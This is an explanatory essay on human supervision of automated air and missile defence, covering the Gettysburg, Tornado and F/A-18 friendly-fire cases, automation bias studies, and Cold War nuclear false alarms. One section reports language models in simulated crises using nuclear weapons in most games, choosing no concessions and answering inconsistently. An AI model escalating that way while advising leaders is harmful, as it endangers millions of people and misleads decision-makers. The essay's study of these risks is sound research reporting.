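Choosing how long software should keep an identification involves a similar trade-off. Eyer writes that before the Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage, an operator on the ship received a valid IFF reply from the fighter the crew later shot down. If the computer had kept the "friendly" label through the gap in coverage, the crew might not have fired. But if it keeps such labels too long, it could assign one to a missile that appears near a friendly aircraft's last position.

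Operators would probably benefit most from seeing which sources support an identification, how old each report is and whether the equipment is working. A single confidence score can hide all three. If the score combines radar with IFF and the IFF receiver has failed, a very precise score may still be wrong. A plain warning that IFF was down would have been more useful to the Gettysburg's new shift than such a score, and it doesn't require a learned model.

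### Why is there no public error rate?

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many harmless tracks a defence examined and how many of them it wrongly treated as attacks. Armed forces don't publish those figures for combat.

The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the carrier's group shot down four Houthi weapons and fired at two friendly fighters, so friendly aircraft made up a third of the known targets. Two would be a tiny share of all the friendly tracks that the group's ships followed during the deployment. The first figure is more useful for judging how reliable a decision to fire is, and the second for judging how safe it is to fly near the ship.

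Near misses are even harder to count. The public didn't learn that the Gettysburg had targeted a third fighter until the Navy released its report. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, but a technical fault stopped the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider. A count of destroyed aircraft would leave out both mistakes, although a commander can learn nearly as much about faulty identification from them as from a hit.

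There are good military reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy that knew a system's thresholds could make its missiles look more like friendly aircraft, or send decoys just suspicious enough to draw fire. But those reasons don't explain why the Navy redacted the names and punishments of those responsible from the Gettysburg report, the most heavily redacted of the four it released that day. Later cases may also be harder to count because, according to Abraham, the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

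Tests can't easily make up for the missing combat data. If a system examines *n* harmless tracks without a mistake, its testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need 3,000 harmless tracks in a row without a mistake, and to show that it is below one in a million, they need three million. The tests would also have to include the conditions that cause mistakes in combat, such as failed data links, tired operators and friendly aircraft returning unexpectedly.

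An error rate for the software alone would leave out much of the risk. The Gettysburg's equipment failed to identify the fighters, but its crew could have withheld fire, and the staff on the carrier could have intervened. Armed forces could publish yearly counts of mistaken engagements and serious near misses by the whole defence, people included, without revealing how any system recognises a target.

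## Can a person usefully supervise a decision that takes seconds?

To stop a mistaken shot, a supervisor has to notice the track, understand what it is, predict what it will do next, decide whether to intervene, and act. Psychologists call the first three steps situational awareness. Each step builds on the one before, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, so an operator who hasn't taken in the display can't predict where the object is going.

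In a few seconds, a person can read what the screen shows but usually can't check whether it is right. Suppose a system warns that it will fire at a track in ten seconds. The operator might need one second to notice, three to read the track's height, speed and supposed identity, two to work out where it is heading, two to decide and one to press a button. These invented times leave one second to spare. If the operator radios another unit to ask whether it has an aircraft there, and the answer takes 15 seconds, the system will fire before the answer comes.

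### Drivers taking over from automated cars

Much of the evidence on how people perform with only seconds to act comes from studies of drivers taking over from an automated car. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's summary, drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimally useful picture of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time up to about seven seconds, after which extra time adds little. The group uses these thresholds to support a proposed five-second minimum before some lethal actions, and it concedes that it relies on driver studies because there is little research on soldiers.

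The comparison with drivers could understate or overstate the time an operator needs. A driver sees the road directly, and braking is a reasonable response to many different hazards. An air defence operator sees a symbol that a computer has already labelled, perhaps wrongly, and both firing and holding fire can kill people. However, an operator on watch should already be looking at the screen, while drivers in such studies are often busy with something else. Seven seconds may be enough to understand a simple scene, but it doesn't follow that it is enough to judge whether a track is hostile.

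### The British Tornado, March 2003

Two mistaken shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq provide better evidence, because investigators examined what the crews knew and how long they had to decide. Both involved the US Army's Patriot system, which has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered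 many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

IFF didn't correct the error. The battery sent an encrypted challenge, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't show in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it, and a complete power failure would have stopped the Tornado from replying to that too. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

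The crew followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. But the British inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

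Accounts differ on whether the crew could have delayed their decision. The inquiry says they had about one minute. In his 2007 study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, says they had less than ten seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the entire time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds.

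The one-minute figure is more believable. The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. An interceptor averaging 1.5 kilometres per second also needs almost seven seconds to fly 10 kilometres, so the shorter estimate would leave hardly any time for detection, an IFF check and a launch. Hawley may have meant only one part of the process. If the crew had a minute, the accident is weaker evidence that people are too slow and stronger evidence that the Army had trained the crew to hurry.

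### The American F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

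The reports were probably not independent. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track" of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A second battery affected by the same interference was therefore a poor check on the first.

The officer directing the fight then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order removed the last barrier to firing, and the system launched an interceptor. Its seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

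According to the Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and somebody violated the procedures for doing so. The official version fits Hawley's account better.

A Patriot crew can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do this and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered that unfair hindsight, and Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, somebody would have had to realise that an order to prepare had caused a launch and that two batteries and a command centre were all wrong.

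### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended and destroyed at least eight. But two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged were friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

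Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel thought a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

The response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows how human control can go too far. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each shot. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get approval against a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

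### Boredom and fading skills

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's study.

The United States had up to 40 Patriot batteries in the war, and they engaged 11 targets in 30 days. If all 40 were on watch throughout, each battery would have engaged a target about once every 110 days on average, even in wartime. Hawley argues that watching a screen closely when nothing happens is hard mental work, and that it is unrealistic to expect people to keep it up for long. Operators also come to believe that checking is unnecessary after the system has been right many times in a row.

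Automation weakens operators' skills as well as their attention. An operator who rarely identifies a track by hand gets slower at it, but must still take over in unusual cases the computer can't handle. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied".

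The Army made supervision harder by reducing both the experience and the training of Patriot crews after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Army investigators later criticised the training as "rote drills". A crew could become very quick at these drills and still not know how to handle a track that didn't fit them.

Better training probably helps, but the evidence so far is disappointing. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to question the computer's identification. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems. He blames this partly on the crews' poor preparation for the test, so it is weak evidence of how a well-trained crew would do. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have made much difference in 2003, because the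 IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. That seems right for the F/A-18, but the inquiry's finding about delay suggests that a crew trained on false alarms might have saved the Tornado.

Cowen and Williams recommend simulated attacks and regular practice to keep operators alert on quiet watches. These drills would expose crews to rare cases they would otherwise never see, although a crew used to frequent drills might mistake a real missile for another exercise.

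Too much work is also a problem. In an experiment published in 2007, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and situational awareness both fell significantly with 16 missiles. Linking more sensors and weapons to one operator can therefore leave too little attention for supervision. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan note in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the Pentagon had already recognised its poor understanding of human decision-making as a significant barrier to networked warfare.

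### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on trusting advice too much or too little in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The experiment also varied how thoroughly participants were told the adviser had been tested. A person who abandons a correct answer for wrong advice has trusted the adviser too much, and one who keeps a wrong answer despite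 good advice has trusted it too little.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse, by giving them confidence in a system before they learn where it fails.

Soldiers may differ from the public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets were less prone to both kinds of error than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

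This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the study can't establish whether their training made the difference. The Patriot crews also had military training, but theirs pushed them towards automation bias. The cadets were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, with no missile approaching and no commander telling them to trust the system.

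A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches half, leaving five. An improved version makes only one mistake in 1,000, but the supervisor now trusts it more and catches only one mistake in ten, leaving 0.9 on average. The machine's mistakes have fallen by a factor of ten, but those the supervisor misses have fallen by a factor of less than six. The combination is still much safer, but almost all of that safety now comes from the machine.

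### Why a veto is weaker than it looks

A person who has to approve each shot and a person who can only veto it may see the same screen for the same number of seconds. If neither responds in time, the system that allows only a veto will fire, while the one that needs approval will not.

Suppose a system flags ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft. The operator recognises every missile and 80 percent of the friendly aircraft among the tracks they finish assessing in time. The table shows the results when they finish 70 percent of the assessments in time and when they finish only 20 percent.

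| Arrangement | Friendly aircraft fired at (70% / 20% assessed) | Missiles left alone (70% / 20% assessed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only with approval | 1.4 / 0.4 | 3 / 8 |
| Fires unless vetoed | 4.4 / 8.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Fires with no human check | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

When time is short, the veto prevents only 1.6 of the ten mistakes. The approval rule prevents nearly all of them but lets eight missiles through, so commanders facing a large attack might still prefer the veto.

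The approval rule is safer for friendly aircraft only if operators refuse to approve tracks they haven't assessed. If they approve those tracks because they have learned to trust the system, the results are the same as under the veto. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He adds that developers sometimes met the official requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

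### Are people the bottleneck?

If supervision is often this weak, an army might do better without it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief from May 2026 makes a careful version of this argument. AI can cut the time needed to gather and interpret information to almost nothing, but it can't speed up a person's decision. An adversary that lets its machines decide will therefore operate orders of magnitude faster than a defender who waits for people. The delay may also add little safety, because a reviewer who redoes the machine's work uses up the time it saved, and one who doesn't can catch only obvious errors.

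The piece says armed forces should either make human review genuine, by slowing the system down or narrowing its task, or acknowledge that the decision is automatic and design controls accordingly. It does not go as far as recommending full autonomy.

The paper's strongest evidence is about cyberattacks. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers fell below one day in 2026. In a network, the attacker also watches the defender and adapts, so the side that decides faster has a continuing advantage.

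The argument applies less well to missile defence. An enemy that takes people out of its launch decisions can attack sooner and coordinate a salvo better, but its missiles don't fly any faster. As in the earlier glider example, early detection leaves people time to decide, however quickly the enemy decided to attack. But people do become the bottleneck when detection is late, salvos are large or interceptors are in orbit. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass of ballistic missiles, where operators who distrust the system could hold it back too much.

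The piece's examples of empty review partly reflect a lack of understanding as well as a lack of time. In Microsoft's "Digital Escort" programme, Americans entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China. The Americans often didn't understand what they were entering, so more time would have helped little.

Its other example is Lavender, a system Israel used to generate lists of suspected militants in Gaza. The piece relies on reports that operators approved targets faster than they could check them. Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of that level, made before operators saw any names.

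### Deciding before the attack

Many defenders of human control now emphasise such earlier decisions. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American military research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them. People can take hours or months to choose the operating mode, mark out zones where the system may fire, close airspace and set the alert level. The final decision to fire has never been a reliable safeguard by itself. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly when a person had decided to shoot.

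The Tornado is a good test of this view. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, and its findings suggest when somebody could have corrected each one:

| Contributing factor | Best chance to correct it |
|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | Before the war |
| Rules of engagement that didn't protect friendly aircraft | Before the war |
| Training to fire early, on generic threats | Before the war, or by waiting during the final minute |
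| Battery without its communications equipment | Before it went on watch |
| Unencrypted IFF codes not loaded | Before it went on watch |
| Fault in the Tornado's IFF | A radio check after take-off |
| Return route that ignored Patriot positions | When planners chose the routes |
| Misleading instructions for aircraft without IFF | Before the war |

The operators had partial control over only one of the eight during the last minute. Some of the corrections would not have slowed the response. For example, with narrower criteria, the computer might have classified the Tornado correctly at once.

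Designers also decide years in advance how much a supervisor can understand in a few seconds. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, according to Ding. The company left it out, so the Vincennes's crew did not have it when they misjudged the airliner.

The F/A-18 case fits this view less well. Commanders who had just learned from a mistake put the launchers on standby, which was the kind of early decision this view recommends. It failed because the person who later changed the setting didn't have the rest of the arrangement in mind. Any rule set in advance has this weakness, since the crew on duty has to know which mode each battery is in and what their next order will do. A display that read "ready: will fire automatically", which an operator can read in a second, might have prevented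 the launch.

Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Years before the war, tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor told its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about people's ability to supervise automated air defence, but it appeared only after the shootdowns, as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). A senior warrant officer who had investigated the accidents told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

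Some information also doesn't exist until the attack begins. Nobody could have known months ahead that the Tornado's IFF would fail that night, and the planners of USS Gettysburg's deployment couldn't have known which fighters would be landing when its crew opened fire. An operator with ten seconds can still use such information if somebody has prepared the question, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on this path, and the answer is already on the screen. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "missile" has little basis for a decision except trust in the machine.

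## Could automated defences turn a false alarm into a war?

A false alarm could lead to war in at least three ways. A defence could destroy something harmless, and its owner could take that for an attack. A false warning could convince leaders that nuclear missiles are on their way and push them to retaliate. Or automated systems on two sides could react to each other before anyone understood what had started the exchange.

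### A mistaken interception

Suppose an American interceptor in orbit, fired before anyone could rule out a peaceful launch, destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a weather satellite. China would still have all its nuclear forces, so its leaders could wait for an explanation before responding. The United States would probably know within minutes what it had hit, and could admit the mistake.

Some deadly mistakes of this kind have not led to war. On 1 September 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner that it said it had mistaken for a military plane, killing 269 people, including a US congressman, as RFE/RL recounts. Neither South Korea nor the United States attacked in response. Iran did not attack in response either when USS Vincennes shot down one of its airliners five years later.

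A dispute over an interception in space could be harder to settle if the rocket carried astronauts, or a satellite that warns China of missile launches. During a crisis, China might see the loss of a warning satellite as the start of an attempt to blind it before a larger attack.

The Korean shootdown also made relations between the superpowers much worse, and 25 days later a Soviet officer had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real.

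### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

By the 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. For missiles from submarines near the coast, an older radar network gave only three to seven minutes. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

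On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got onto the live warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president wasn't aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and radar stations reported no missiles. The group says that after six minutes the satellites hadn't confirmed an attack either, and leaders decided against retaliating.

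Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning. The aide reported that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

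Three more false alarms occurred in 1980. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. Another, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000", but a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Commanders saw reports of two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars showed no missiles, so commanders called off the alert.

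Technicians then changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. When a similar error occurred on 6 June, the new software did not immediately identify it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and bomber crews went on alert again.

The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. The missiles would have taken more than 20 minutes to arrive. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off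 high clouds for rocket exhaust.

### Why people doubted the machines

The officers of 1979 were right to treat calm relations as evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack tonight is one in a million, an alarm is 99.9 percent likely to be false. In a crisis that raises the chance to one in 100, the same alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. If a separate sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks then shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 9 percent.

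But checking an alarm against the separate sensor takes time. In the first minutes, any missiles would still have been below the ground radar's horizon, so the lack of a radar detection gave Petrov very weak evidence of a false alarm. He had to rely on his belief that a war would start with a massive attack. That belief would not have helped identify the false alarm in 1979, when the screens showed a massive attack, and it would have been wrong if the United States had aimed a few missiles at the Soviet leadership.

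Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead. But according to *Time*, he also promised that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data, because people would check it. Huessy similarly argues in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, based on a Senate investigation, that the false alarms did not come close to causing a war.

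The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, arguing that the same errors might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Both views fit the record. The checks worked every time, but most of these alarms came when people had good reason to expect peace.

A program that compared NORAD's messages with the satellite and radar data could have done some of the checking, and would have found the error of 3 June at once. The failed correction three days later is a reason to test such a program thoroughly, but not to do without it. The danger would come from letting a computer retaliate, because it would act on any errors its designers had not foreseen.

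### Who has promised human control of nuclear weapons?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, gives their wording:

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
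| Britain and France | August 2022, with the United States | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control |
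| Pakistan | In a submission to the United Nations | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel and North Korea | None listed | |

Israel doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make promises about how it will control them. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers have their orders in advance, not that a computer would launch the missiles.

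The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s because it feared an attack that would kill its leaders. Perimeter could start a retaliatory strike if it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a bunker still had to send the final command, so even Perimeter arguably had a human in the loop.

The seven promises are useful, but the Arms Control Association says the states have no agreed definitions and aren't discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. The American, British and French promises cover the information used to make the decision, while the joint statement by China and the United States mentions only the decision itself. This difference matters because in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people kept full control of the decision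 and the danger came from the information they received.

None of these statements covers missile defence, so a state could keep its promises and still let a computer fire interceptors, which in the American system carry no nuclear warheads.

### The flash crash of 2010

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a worry about "flash wars", in which fast automated systems escalate a conflict that nobody intended. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares, already down more than 300 points that day, fell almost 600 more in about five minutes. It regained most of the sudden loss within roughly 20 minutes.

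American regulators published their explanation that September. An investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This increased trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the fund's sale caused.

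An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Whether such a chain of reactions grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose every hostile act provokes 1.2 acts in return, on average. A single act then leads to about 38 acts in the 20th round. If each act provokes only 0.8, the exchange has nearly died out by then. Speed doesn't change either result, but it does change how long people have to interrupt the exchange. Twenty rounds take 20 seconds at one round per second and nearly three weeks at one round per day.

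Two missile defences facing each other would normally provoke almost no response from each other, because each fires at incoming objects and not at the other side's territory. Even if one fires at a nonexistent missile, the other has nothing to shoot at unless it mistakes the interceptor for an attack. The exchange can grow only if a system also strikes back, or if one side's precautions alarm the other. An automatic cyber counter-attack most resembles the market, because it is fast and repeatable and hits the other side's network.

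One side's alert can also lead the other to raise its own. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, causing a "chain reaction". An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

In other ways war is slower than trading, because missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them. But the exchanges could stop all trading at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards. No equivalent body can stop two armies at once, and no one can undo the sinking of a ship. CNAS (2021) warns that if combat outpaced human control, leaders might lose the ability to manage escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

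### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND explored these dangers through a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Human players took the roles of China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asian conflict in which all of them had many autonomous systems. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account of the game, speed only partly explains the escalation.

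Early in the game, Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China watched. Later, on the advice of its AI, China used a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Nobody had died, so China may have thought the risk was low. But Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

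The players had trouble understanding why a machine had recommended an action, and they attacked uncrewed targets more readily than crewed ones. Both problems could arise without machine speed. The first deaths came when people decided to sink the submarine. The automatic missile defences, the part of the game most relevant here, did not worsen the crisis before the fighting began.

RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces were uncrewed. Japan and the United States were closer to that arrangement, but it also left them reacting to China's moves. A single game can suggest how a conflict might go wrong but not how often it would, because with other players the blockade might never have taken place.

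### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the players with language models, which can play the same crisis many times. An early experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

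In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession.

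In Payne's simulated games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time when there was no deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, as an accident or a misunderstood order might, and the opponent couldn't tell that the model hadn't chosen it. These substitutions caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

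Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

The gap between 95 and 2 percent is smaller than it looks. Payne counted games, each with about 31 choices. A model that used nuclear weapons at random in 2 percent of its choices would use them at least once in nearly half of such games. Differences in study design probably explain much of the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent who could exploit restraint, and every game had a winner, while Jensen and colleagues asked separate multiple-choice questions.

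Neither experiment predicts what a real government would do. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) doesn't claim that models directly mirror human leaders or states. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and didn't let the models ask for more information, the step that resolved the 1979 false alarm. Their results apply only to the model versions they tested.

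The experiments also don't test the software that fires interceptors, which doesn't choose between policies. They are more relevant to a language model that advises leaders during an alarm. For that use, the most worrying result may be inconsistency, which a leader who asked only once would not see. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

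### How a shield could prevent a war

Interceptors target missiles, so a defence that fires at a false alarm may waste some expensive interceptors, but leaders who respond to one with a nuclear strike kill millions of people. A country that can respond to a doubtful warning by defending itself does not have to choose between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war.

A defence could also stop a real missile launched by accident or without authority. If four interceptors each have a 60 percent chance of hitting it, and don't all fail for the same reason, they will stop it about 97 percent of the time. The country under attack would then have no destroyed city to avenge, and both governments could find out what had happened.

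In most small attacks, though, a missile defence does more to save lives than to give a president time to decide. One or two missiles can't destroy a large nuclear force, so a president could wait for them to land even without a defence. A limited defence helps least in a large attack, when time is short because the attack could destroy missiles in their silos. A defence that stopped 40 of 500 warheads would let 460 through.

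The exception is a small "decapitation" attack on the leadership. A few missiles from a submarine could reach Washington within minutes, and a president who expected to be killed might feel forced to order retaliation immediately or to authorise others in advance to do so. A shield that could probably stop those missiles would make waiting safer. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland".

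### Why rivals fear a shield

China or Russia could see the same shield very differently. Suppose a rival has 300 single-warhead missiles, and an American shield can stop at most 40.

| Situation | Missiles the rival launches | Warheads that get through the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | 300 | 260 |
| The rival retaliates after a first strike has destroyed 90 percent of its missiles | 30 | 0 |
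| The rival launches on warning, before the strike arrives | 300 | 260 |

The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, but it could stop every warhead in a weakened retaliation. The rival may therefore fear that the United States could strike first and survive the response. The rival could restore the threat of 260 warheads by launching on warning, but then a false alarm could start a war. An American shield can therefore reduce the time the rival's leaders have to think, even if it gives American leaders more.

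Golden Dome's announced priorities are more modest than those in President Trump's original order of January 2025, which called for defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". They are also easier to reconcile with stability. But a rival has to plan for what the system could do, and Guetlein's second stage, due by 2035, is supposed to add directed energy and other new technology.

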